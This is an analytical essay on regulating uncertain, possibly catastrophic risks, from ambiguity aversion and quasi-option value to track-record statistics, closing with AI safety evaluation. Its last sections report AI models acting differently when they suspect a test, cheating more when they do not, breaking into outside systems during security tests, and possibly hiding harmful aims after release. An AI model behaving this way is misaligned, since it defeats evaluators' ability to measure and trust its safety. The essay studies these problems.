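In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) defend people who refuse to settle on one probability. They entered the details of an imaginary 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators of heart disease risk, which gave ten-year risks ranging from 25 to 53 per cent. Savage's axioms require the smoker to adopt some probability and act on it, but they don't determine which one. Gilboa and Marinacci argue that basing a serious decision on an arbitrary number is hardly rational, and that admitting one doesn't know may be more sensible.

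They also think that urn examples make ambiguity look easier to handle than it is. A player who knows nothing about an urn can reasonably treat red and black alike, or can choose a colour by tossing a coin, which gives him an even chance of winning whatever the mix. Someone who wants to know the chance that a new technology will cause a catastrophe has no similar method.

The case against the worst-case rule is that it leads to absurd behaviour once people can learn. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, show that someone who follows it may refuse free information. Take a player who has chosen "black or yellow" in Ellsberg's second urn, which wins two times in three. Before he commits, a referee offers to tell him whether the ball is yellow. If it is, he wins. If it isn't, the chance of black is between zero and two-thirds and that of red is between one-third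 and one, so under the rule he switches to red. He would then win on red or yellow, which might happen only one time in three. If he foresees this, he will prefer not to be told.

A regulator who followed the rule could likewise prefer to skip a free safety study, which is a strange result for a rule meant to deal with ignorance. Some theorists have avoided the problem by changing how the player revises his beliefs, but then his beliefs after hearing the same news depend on what he had planned to do. This seems a good reason not to base regulation on the worst-case rule. But rejecting the rule doesn't answer Gilboa and Marinacci's complaint about arbitrary numbers, because a regulator may still have no idea which probability to use.

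Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's results as a sensible habit applied in the wrong place. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers a bet at secret odds may have rigged them, but people stay suspicious even when nobody has tampered with the urn and the suspicion makes no sense. Regulators often have good reason to be suspicious, because a company that applies to sell a new product usually knows more about it than the agency does, and missing data may mean that the results were bad. This supports making the company produce its evidence, but it doesn't justify a lower risk tolerance when the company is as ignorant as the agency.

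The rule would be especially awkward for AI, because experts' estimates of the chance of extinction range from almost nothing to 10 or 20 per cent. The decision would depend on the most pessimistic estimate that still counted as plausible. If doing without AI could also plausibly expose humanity to another catastrophe, the decision would depend on which of the two poorly understood dangers had the worse upper estimate.

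### Why the uncertain product can be the better choice

Viscusi and Zeckhauser call ambiguity aversion a mistake. They also argue that if two drugs carry the same expected risk, a regulator who can learn and change course should prefer the one whose risk is more uncertain.

Their simplest example is a patient who needs treatment twice. Treatment A works half the time. Treatment B has an unknown success rate, with every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, so it also works half the time on average. If B works at the first attempt, the chance that it will work again rises to two-thirds. If it fails, the patient switches to A. Using A both times gives one success on average, whereas starting with B gives

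½ × (1 + ⅔) + ½ × (0 + ½) ≈ 1.08.

The advantage comes entirely from the ambiguity. If doctors had already seen B work in 100 of 200 cases, one more result would barely change their estimate, and the patient would gain almost nothing by starting with B.

The same reasoning applies to the product that kills either 2 or 18 people per million users a year. Suppose that one year of sales reveals which figure is right, and that the regulator then keeps whichever product is safer. Over ten years, the deaths per million users are:

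| Choice | First year | Next nine years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the familiar product | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Try the new one, which kills 2 | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Try the new one, which kills 18, then switch back | 18 | 90 | 108 |
| Average for trying the new one | 10 | 54 | 64 |

Over the last nine years, deaths average 6 a year, halfway between 2 and 10, so trying the new product leads to an expected 10 + 9 × 6 = 64 deaths instead of 100. A bad product causes only 8 extra deaths because the regulator withdraws it after a year, while a good one prevents 80. The first year's users face no extra risk on average, which matters to Viscusi and Zeckhauser because they don't want doctors to sacrifice early patients for the benefit of later ones.

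The gain depends on the regulator being able to withdraw a bad product. Otherwise the average total would be 100 and the trial would save nobody. US chemical law came close to preventing withdrawal in the case of asbestos, when a court overturned most of a ban that the EPA had spent ten years preparing. By making withdrawal harder, grandfathering undermines the best argument for letting new products in early. An agency that can act quickly against products already on sale can be more lenient about admitting new ones.

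The example also assumes that one year is enough to tell a good product from a bad one. With 10 million users, the bad product would kill 180 people and the good one 20, a difference that doctors would probably notice if they could trace the deaths to the product. In a trial of 3,000 people, about the largest that the FDA usually sees before approving a drug, even the bad product would most likely kill nobody. Viscusi and Zeckhauser say that often the only realistic way to find such rare side effects is to put the drug on sale and watch for them. Of 548 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999, 45 later received the agency's most serious type of warning and 16 left the market. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think that an agency that almost never has to withdraw a drug is almost certainly too strict.

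### Adding a small chance of catastrophe

With 10 million users, the trial saves 360 lives over the ten years. Now suppose that the new product also has a chance *p* of causing an irreversible catastrophe in its first year, which would kill *H* people. The expected number of extra deaths is *p* × *H*, so the trial is worthwhile only if

*p* × *H* < 360.

If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, *p* must be below 4.5 in 100 million. A risk far too small to observe in a year of sales is therefore enough to rule out a product that is otherwise well worth trying.

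This does not refute Viscusi and Zeckhauser, because the extra term makes the expected risks unequal. Without that term, each product would kill an average of 100 of the 10 million users in the first year. With *p* at the limit, the new one would kill an average of 460 people. Its higher expected toll is the reason to reject it, so even a regulator completely indifferent to ambiguity would do so.

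Their argument can still hold when the harm is irreversible. In another of their examples, a patient dies the first time a treatment fails, and the uncertain treatment is still the better choice. To see why, imagine that humanity must choose between two sources of energy. One has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone each year. The other has either no chance of doing so or a 2 per cent chance every year, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Even if nobody could ever switch, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century with the first source and a 57 per cent chance with the second. The uncertain source gives better odds because it might be perfectly safe, whereas the known one would expose people to the same danger every year.

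AI rarely presents a choice like this, because doing without a new AI system does not normally mean accepting an alternative with an equal and known chance of killing everyone. Doing without AI may, as Bostrom argues, leave some risk of extinction that a safe AI could have reduced. In that case, *p* should be the net increase in extinction risk. If that increase were zero or negative, the objection to the trial would no longer apply.

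The limit on *p* also depends on how long the danger lasts. If the chance of catastrophe recurred every year that the product was on sale, the regulator would run the risk for an average of 5.5 years (the first year, plus nine more in half of the cases). The yearly limit would fall to about 8 in a billion. That is within the range that Stuart Russell proposed for extinction, but only by coincidence, since the numbers here are invented. A trial expected to save 3.6 million lives instead of 360 would justify a one-off risk of up to 4.5 in 10,000.

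The extinction risk this calculation allows therefore depends on the AI system's benefits. The limit is very strict for systems with modest benefits and much looser for one that might cure most diseases, at least if only people now alive count. Counting future generations would make *H* larger and the limit stricter.

### Quasi-option value

When trying something new is too dangerous, it may still be possible to learn by waiting. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how to put a value on waiting to learn. They studied development that permanently destroys a natural area.

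Suppose that a government can turn a forest into farmland now or decide later. The farm would be worth *D* in the later period. The forest would be worth *F*, but nobody will know *F* until then, because it depends on, say, whether the trees contain a useful drug. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a general formula, which in this case becomes

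quasi-option value = E[max(*F*, *D*)] − max(E[*F*], *D*),

where E stands for the average over the possible values of *F*. The first term is what the government can expect if it chooses after learning *F*. The second is what it can expect if it has to choose on the average alone. The difference is never negative, because knowing more before choosing cannot make the best choice worse.

Suppose the forest will prove to be worth either $300 million or $20 million, with equal odds, and the farm would be worth $200 million. The forest is worth $160 million on average, so a government that looked only at averages would clear it. A government that waited would keep the forest if it proved to be worth $300 million and clear it otherwise, for an average of $250 million. The quasi-option value is therefore $50 million. If farming the land in the meantime would earn $30 million more than leaving the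 forest alone, the government should wait. If it would earn $60 million more, the government should clear the forest immediately, even though the forest can never be restored. Arrow and Fisher said explicitly that an irreversible action may still be worth taking.

The formula also gives the value of learning in the product example, where the aim is to minimize deaths. A regulator who knows which product is safer can expect 6 deaths per million a year, and one who doesn't can expect 10. Over nine years, the difference of 4 adds up to the 36 lives per million that the trial saves. Viscusi and Zeckhauser's case for trying the new drug and Arrow and Fisher's case for leaving the forest alone have the same mathematical basis. They lead to opposite advice because a regulator can learn about the drug by allowing its sale and can later withdraw it, while a government can learn about the forest by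 leaving it alone and cannot restore it once it is destroyed.

Few researchers have measured quasi-option value in practice, and the results vary. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey about cleaning up an Iowa lake, people valued the chance to learn more for another year at over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement itself. That figure is not very reliable, because the survey asked only 158 people a hypothetical question.

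### When waiting teaches nothing

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone clears the forest. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. Another economist had pointed out that people can learn some facts only by going ahead, and in their reply Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning. An oil company, for instance, may have to drill to find out whether the seabed holds oil. If going ahead is the only way to learn, waiting has no quasi-option value, and the prospect of learning is a reason to do at least some of the work now.

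Fisher and Hanemann thought that independent learning was more common in environmental decisions. For example, biologists can study the medicinal uses of forest plants without anyone felling the forest. Fisher and Hanemann also noted that when people must act to learn, a little action may be enough. An oil company may learn nearly as much from a few exploratory wells as it would from a whole oilfield.

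With AI, some of the learning is probably independent, because researchers can study existing models without building a more dangerous one. But it is hard to be sure how a much more capable system would behave until someone builds it. Developers could build it and test it in isolation before release. This would be the equivalent of an exploratory well, provided that the isolation held and the system behaved in the tests as it would outside.

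Suppose that an AI system would save 100 million lives but might kill all 8 billion people, and that the chance of this catastrophe is equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent. The average risk is 1 per cent, which is equivalent to 80 million deaths, so launching the system immediately would save an expected net 20 million lives. If the launch were delayed for research, the system would save 10 million fewer people.

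If the research revealed the true risk, the developer would launch only if that risk was zero. The expected gain would be half of 90 million, or 45 million lives, and waiting would be clearly better. If the research revealed nothing, the gain after the delay would be only 10 million lives, and launching at once would have been better. A launch that went well would raise the probability that the system was safe only from 50 to about 50.5 per cent, because even the dangerous version would usually do no harm the first time.

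Someone who wants to delay AI to learn about its risks should therefore be able to say what research will happen during the delay and how it could change the decision. A person who thinks the risk is too high, whatever the research finds, doesn't need this argument.

### Whether expected news justifies acting early

Supporters of precaution often say that scientific uncertainty does not justify delay. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international agreement on the environment, applies this principle to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000), Gollier, Jullien and Treich examined whether economic theory supports the principle.

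They modelled a possibly toxic substance that people use in two periods. The damage is proportional to the total amount used, as it roughly is with asbestos or carbon dioxide. In one version of the model, scientists learn more about the toxicity before the second period, and in the other they learn nothing. The researchers asked in which version people should use less of the substance at the start.

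Expecting to learn more about the substance's risks has two opposite effects on prevention today. People can use the substance freely now and cut back later if the news is bad, which is an argument for less prevention. But they will also use a lot of it later if the news is good, and they may want to prepare for that larger future risk by being more careful now.

The second effect is stronger only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their aversion to risk. Risk aversion measures how much they dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how much more they save when their future income becomes less certain. For a utility function *v*, which measures how much people value consumption, the condition is

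−*v*‴/*v*″ > 2 × (−*v*″/*v*′).

With the form of *v* that economists use most often, this holds only for people who would happily accept a coin toss that either doubles or halves their wealth. Many people would refuse that bet, and for them, in this model, the prospect of better science is a reason to do slightly less at first. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions restrictive but plausible, and the result gives Rio's position only limited support.

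The model fits damage that builds up gradually, and people in it can always respond to bad news by using less. It is little help in judging a sudden catastrophe that leaves nobody to respond. It also only compares having more news with having less. Even where expected news weakens the case for early prevention, the danger may still be large enough to justify it.

Spending on prevention can be irreversible too. A power company that has to install a $100 million scrubber may be unable to recover the money if the scrubber later proves unnecessary. The OECD points out that climate policy involves two kinds of irreversible loss, because money spent on controls may be impossible to recover, and greenhouse gases go on warming the planet while governments wait. Quasi-option value can therefore favour either early controls or waiting.

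### Benefits that never come back

Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, made the best-known objection to treating caution as the safe choice. He attacked the strong form of the precautionary principle. One example is a 1998 statement by a group of environmentalists and scientists, which calls for precautions before anyone has established cause and effect and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Sunstein argued that this principle "leads in no direction at all". Banning a drug creates a risk for the patients it would have helped, and allowing it creates a risk for those it might harm, so a principle that forbids creating risks forbids both.

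In his view, people find the principle useful only because they overlook some of the dangers. They notice losses from the status quo more than benefits they never receive, and they worry more about unfamiliar risks than about larger familiar ones. Both habits work against new products and could help explain the new-risk bias that Huber attributed mainly to politics.

The objection is strong against a rule that ignores the size of the risks on each side. It is weaker against a numerical limit on the chance of catastrophe, because such a limit allows some risk. The limit still has to account for what people lose by waiting, and those losses can be permanent. If a patient dies before a drug reaches the market, that death is as permanent as one caused by the drug. Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility* that every loss is in a sense irreversible, because time moves in one direction.

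Irreversibility alone is therefore a poor reason to prefer waiting, but some losses leave people less able to correct the mistake than others. If an agency delays a good drug for a year, patients die, but the agency can still approve the drug the next year. After human extinction, nobody can correct anything. Sunstein himself accepts something like this distinction. His *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm pay to keep the option of preventing it later, and that they take special precautions against catastrophes.

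How much delay is justified depends on the benefits lost in the meantime and on whether the agency will approve the product when the evidence improves. Agencies do not always do so. The American ban on cyclamate is still in force decades after the case for it weakened, though it has done very little harm because people have other sweeteners. A ban on AI that stayed in force after the case for it weakened could prevent AI from saving a great many lives, if Bostrom is even partly right about the benefits.

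## Short track records and tolerances that relax with experience

A regulator who lets a new product onto the market to learn about it must later decide how much the first few years have shown about its safety. A clean record is weak evidence about rare failures, even though it makes the product look safe.

### What a record without failures proves

If a machine has the same small chance *p* of failing every year, the chance of no failures in *n* independent machine-years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, where 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure. For example, if 1,500 people take a new painkiller and none has a bad reaction, the upper limit on the true rate is still one in 500.

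To support a limit of one in 10,000 a year, a regulator needs about 30,000 machine-years without a failure. A hundred machines would take 300 years to accumulate them. If one machine failed, the requirement would rise to about 47,000 machine-years.

Because 3/*n* is an upper limit, a perfectly safe machine with a short record gets the same figure as a dangerous one that has been lucky. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how using 3/*n* in medicine can make a side effect look more common than it is. When a side effect turns up only after a drug is on sale, under regulatory guidance, companies should derive its frequency from 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of patients studied.

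The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that when a study reports no harm from a drug, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients. For example, a six-month trial can't detect a cancer that takes 20 years to appear.

Nuclear power has one of the longest records of any dangerous technology, with about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. Even if no reactor core had ever melted, that record would support a limit of only about one in 6,700 per reactor per year. In 1975 a team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, calculated for the NRC that an American reactor would suffer a core melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The core at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, when American plants had run for roughly 500 reactor-years. If Rasmussen's estimate was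 right, the chance of a melt by then was about 2.5 per cent.

Rasmussen's rate would imply about one core melt worldwide by now, and large power reactors have had three such accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the rate were right, three or more would happen by chance about 8 per cent of the time, and Rasmussen had not studied Chernobyl's design. If the three reactors that melted at Fukushima count separately, the total is five, which would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. But a single tsunami disabled all three, so they were not independent trials. Rasmussen was probably too optimistic, but it is still unclear by how much, even after half a century of experience.

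Westinghouse calculates that its newer AP1000 reactor will suffer core damage less than once in a million years. Even if all of the world's 400-odd reactors were AP1000s, confirming that from experience would take about 7,000 years, so a regulator setting limits this low has to rely on the calculation.

### Doubt about the calculation

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a calculation gives the chance of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. The full chance is

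P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose that a model puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million. There is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong, and in that case the true risk is one in 100. The overall risk is then

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. That is 100 times the model's figure, and 99 per cent of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

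Assuming a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the leading journals. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. In 1954 American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

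The paper's main example was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the risk of a collider producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion a year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed. The analysis did prove to be flawed, because it relied partly on the Earth's long survival, and people could only have observed a planet that had survived, however dangerous such events were. The collider had been running for five years before anyone corrected this.

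The corrected calculation gave an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion a year. A flawed safety argument therefore doesn't mean that the danger is real. The risk estimate depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what that chance is. Their method makes explicit a guess that was hidden in the original calculation, but it doesn't provide the knowledge needed to replace that guess.

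They also consider the objection that an error could just as easily have made the estimate too high. They reply that almost any correction to an estimate extremely close to zero will raise it. By the same reasoning, doubt should lower an estimate extremely close to certainty. Doubt makes little difference to an estimate of around 10 per cent unless the chance of a flaw is large. For AI, the argument is therefore mainly a reason to distrust assurances that the risk is tiny. It gives less support to people who put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, whose own arguments may well be wrong.

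Models of old hazards are flawed too, but a long record limits how wrong they can be. If an engineer's theory of car crashes is mistaken, the yearly count of deaths will show it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same point to court cases about new experiments, where a judge may hear that the odds of disaster are below one in 10<sup>40</sup>. The estimate is far more likely than that to be wrong. Model error is therefore a good answer to Huber's point that people are ignorant about old hazards too, at least for rare and severe harms.

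A strict AI tolerance would be demanding because the safety argument itself could be flawed. If a developer had to keep the chance of extinction below one in 100 million, the looser end of Stuart Russell's range, and its safety argument had a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance of extinction given a flawed argument would have to be below one in a million. Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments. Four arguments, each with a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, would have a one in 100 million chance of all being flawed, but only if they were fully independent, which they would not be if they relied on the same tests of the same model.

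### Weitzman's argument about fat tails

A short record causes another difficulty when the size of the loss is uncertain. Suppose that yearly losses follow a bell curve with a known average. An analyst with centuries of data knows how widely the losses vary, and can put the chance of a loss five standard deviations above the average at about one in 3.5 million. An analyst with five years of data must estimate the variation from five numbers and may greatly underestimate it. The usual statistical allowance for that error raises the chance to about one in 490. The tail is fatter because the analyst has so little data, and the losses themselves may be no worse.

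In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman used this effect in an argument about climate change, which he called the dismal theorem. He asked how much people today should give up to guarantee a little more consumption in the future. In economists' most common utility function, an extra dollar matters more the poorer a person is, and its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. With a fat-tailed chance of ruin, the average value of that extra dollar is infinite.

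Weitzman put a limit on how bad ruin could be instead of recommending that people give up everything they have. His answer then depended heavily on where he put the limit. A simpler case with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a disaster killing 1,000 people has a one in 100 chance of happening each year, and each tenfold larger disaster is only five times rarer. Disasters of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 deaths then contribute 10, 20 and 40 expected deaths a year. The total is 150 if the worst possible disaster kills a million people and 1,270 if it kills a billion. If each tenfold larger disaster were 20 times rarer instead, the total would stay below 20 however large the worst one was.

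William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that people would pay without limit to avoid a tiny chance of ruin. They don't, since they spend only modest sums watching for asteroids. The same reasoning would also require unlimited spending against every other conceivable catastrophe. Robert Pindyck showed that if there is a limit on how bad ruin can be, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange added that the infinite value applies to the first small amount of guaranteed consumption, so the best total amount to spend can still be finite.

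These replies defeat the infinite result, but they don't justify trusting a calculation that ignores the worst cases, because the answer still depends on how bad those cases could be and how quickly worse cases become rarer. For AI, the number of people alive limits immediate deaths, so the expected toll of an extinction risk is finite unless the calculation also counts an unlimited future.

A related worry is that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone could stop anything by describing a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost, answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues argue more generally that dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to, so the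 two risks cancel out.

### Relaxing the proof or relaxing the tolerance

Even when old and new products face the same tolerance, a burden of proof restricts new ones most, but the restriction need not last. Suppose the limit for serious accidents is one in 10,000 per lift per year, and makers must show with 95 per cent confidence that they meet it. An old design has run for 50,000 lift-years without a serious accident, which supports an upper bound on the risk of about one in 17,000, so it passes. A new design has run for 500 lift-years without one, which supports a bound of about one in 167, so the regulator allows it only in buildings where an engineer inspects it every week. As the new design's record grows, the regulator can drop the inspections while keeping the tolerance at one in 10,000 for both designs.

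Alternatively, the regulator could hold the new design to one in a million at first and raise the limit to one in 10,000 after ten years. The new design then does face a lower tolerance, and the regulator needs a reason for it. One reason might be that nobody yet knows whether the product is useful enough to justify any risk. But the public getting used to the product is a poor reason to accept more danger.

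The *Challenger* disaster shows how familiarity with a risk can lead people to accept it. NASA had previously flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets on several of them, and managers came to treat the damage as acceptable because the shuttles had returned. Some managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it nearer one in 100. Twenty-four safe flights were only enough to support an upper limit of about 12 per cent on that chance. The seals failed on the twenty-fifth flight, in January 1986, and all seven astronauts died. NASA lost two shuttles in the programme's 135 flights.

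### Twin-engine flights far from airports

Aviation is a better example of easing a rule as evidence accumulates. From 1953, American rules required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, at the speed they could fly on one engine. Piston engines failed often, and if one failed, the pilot needed to land before the other did. Jet engines were much more reliable, and in 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to allow approved airlines to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport. In 1988 it extended the limit to 180 minutes.

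To earn these extensions under the 1988 guidance, an airline normally needed a year's experience with the aircraft and engine before flying up to 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at 120 minutes before moving to 180. The FAA also looked for the engine type to have had no more than about 0.05 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours across the world's fleet for the 120-minute limit, and no more than about 0.02 for the 180-minute limit.

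If engines fail independently, these criteria imply the following risks:

| Longest diversion | Shutdowns per engine-hour | Chance that the second engine stops during the diversion | Chance of losing both engines, per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 180 minutes | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 420 million |

The 180-minute limit allowed aircraft to fly further from an airport than before, but their passengers faced about a quarter of the earlier risk. The FAA had relaxed the restriction without raising the level of risk it tolerated.

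The calculation shares the weakness that Ord and colleagues describe, because a single cause can stop both engines. In 2001 an Air Transat jet lost both engines over the Atlantic when it ran out of fuel, after faulty maintenance led to a leak. Its pilots glided it to an airport in the Azores, and everyone survived.

The FAA did not always require operating experience. In 1995 it approved the Boeing 777 for routes up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport, before the aircraft had carried a paying passenger. Boeing had put a test aircraft through 1,000 flight cycles, too few to show much about rare failures, but it had also studied the faults in its earlier twin-engine aircraft and designed the 777 to avoid them. In 2007 the FAA extended some of its requirements for such routes to passenger aircraft with three or four engines, but exempted those built before 2015 from the new design standards.

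### The recombinant DNA guidelines

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they feared that the gut bacterium *E. coli* might acquire genes that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics, and then escape. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, issued guidelines for the laboratories it supported. These banned six kinds of experiment and sorted the rest into four levels of physical containment, the highest of which required a sealed laboratory like those used for the deadliest germs. Riskier experiments also had to use bacterial strains that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

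The NIH relaxed the guidelines quickly. Revisions that took effect in January 1979 exempted some experiments. A year later, scientists could do most work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* at the lowest level of containment, and in 1982 the NIH dropped the bans.

No accident had happened, but a few years without one was poor evidence about the risk of a rare epidemic. Better evidence came from attempts to produce the harm. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the laboratory strain could not readily become an epidemic germ, partly because it survived so badly in the human gut. NIH scientists then put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into the bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected. Such an experiment can provide better evidence than thousands of laboratory-years without an accident because it tests the feared mechanism directly.

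The NIH never set a numerical limit on the risk, so it's impossible to prove that only the evidence changed and not the tolerance for risk. Scientists also wanted looser rules for their own work and worried about competition from abroad. But the evidence supported looser rules too, and decades of genetic engineering have not produced the epidemic scientists feared.

### Why some rules relax and others only tighten

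In both cases, the people who wanted the rule relaxed could produce the evidence. Airlines stood to save a lot of fuel, and scientists wanted to get on with their research. The agencies could also change their guidance without new legislation. By contrast, the Delaney clause on food additives has no procedure for easing a ban, even when the danger to people looks slight.

Aviation had the further advantage of frequent small failures. A twin-engine aircraft that loses one engine normally lands safely, so the FAA could count hundreds of single failures and estimate the chance of a double one. A regulator has no such data when the only informative failure is a disaster. A decade without a disaster doesn't show which rules are unnecessary, since any of them may have prevented one. After an accident, however, the rule to add is usually obvious.

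Lenient rules can also be hard to tighten. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (Wansley, 2016) argues that American agencies often wait too long to regulate a new technology. They must justify a rule with a cost-benefit analysis, answer every serious comment and defend the rule in court, which is hard when basic facts are missing. While they wait, the industry grows and gains political influence, and by the time the facts are known, it can block the rule. Wansley gives fracking and e-cigarettes as examples.

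Wansley proposes letting agencies restrict a new technology temporarily while they run experiments on it. When the experiments end, the agency would have to write a normal rule or lift the restriction. This would protect against both an industry that becomes too powerful to regulate and a temporary ban that never ends. But Wansley warns that randomised experiments may be impossible or unethical for catastrophic risks, and that some harms take decades to appear. The proposal therefore fits e-cigarettes better than the most dangerous uses of AI.

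### Operating experience with AI

AI companies already use experience with old models as evidence about new ones. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic reasoned that its earlier models could not have hidden harmful aims through such extensive use, so the lack of warning signs meant its training methods probably tend not to produce such aims. It gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance on its predecessor than earlier models had been on theirs. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

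Anthropic's earlier *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) set conditions under which its findings about Claude Opus 4 would also cover later models. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. By comparison, an aircraft engine model can stay in production for decades and accumulate millions of operating hours.

If each new model counts as one trial, ten earlier models without hidden aims would support an upper limit no lower than about 26 per cent on the chance that the next one has them. Millions of conversations with the same model don't lower that limit much, because every copy would share the same hidden aim. They are excellent evidence about ordinary mistakes, though. Thirty million conversations without a particular error support a limit of one in 10 million for that error, provided people go on using the model in the same way.

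A track record also depends on someone noticing the failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. It missed a batch containing the fourth, which dated from January and was found only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. That is reassuring, but 481 million is too large a value of *n* for the 3/*n* rule, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything.

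So far, experience has not led Anthropic to relax its assessment. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's second risk report, says its rating for misalignment rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August. The company was also less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, explaining that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that dangerous abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

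### Tests that models recognise

Developers could make up for short records by testing models heavily before release, as Boeing did with the 777. But an AI model, unlike an engine, may behave differently when it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

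Suppose a model passes 3,000 such tests without a failure. The upper limit on its failure rate is one in 1,000 if it behaves the same way in real use. If only the 4 per cent of tests that it didn't suspect were tests are informative, the sample falls to 120 and the limit rises to one in 40.

Suspicion doesn't always change behaviour, so the truth may lie between these figures. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that internal signs of test awareness were linked to a choice the model made in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic said little about whether the awareness improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much.

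Small experiments show that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7 per cent. The same line reduced cheating by the older Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

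Safety tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one both changed its results substantially, but in opposite directions. A developer therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always worse.

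One response is to gather more evidence from real use, in stages. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before allowing wider internal use, and that the most worrying behaviour appeared only during that later, monitored use. It recommends staged release with live monitoring and repeated authorisation. This resembles the FAA's progression from 60 to 120 to 180 minutes, and would let a developer gain more freedom while the tolerance stays fixed.

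Staged release works best for failures that give some warning. Unlike an aircraft engine, a model could in principle conceal a harmful aim for many months after release because it could not risk getting caught. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility but considered it very unlikely for its models up to Claude Opus 4.6.

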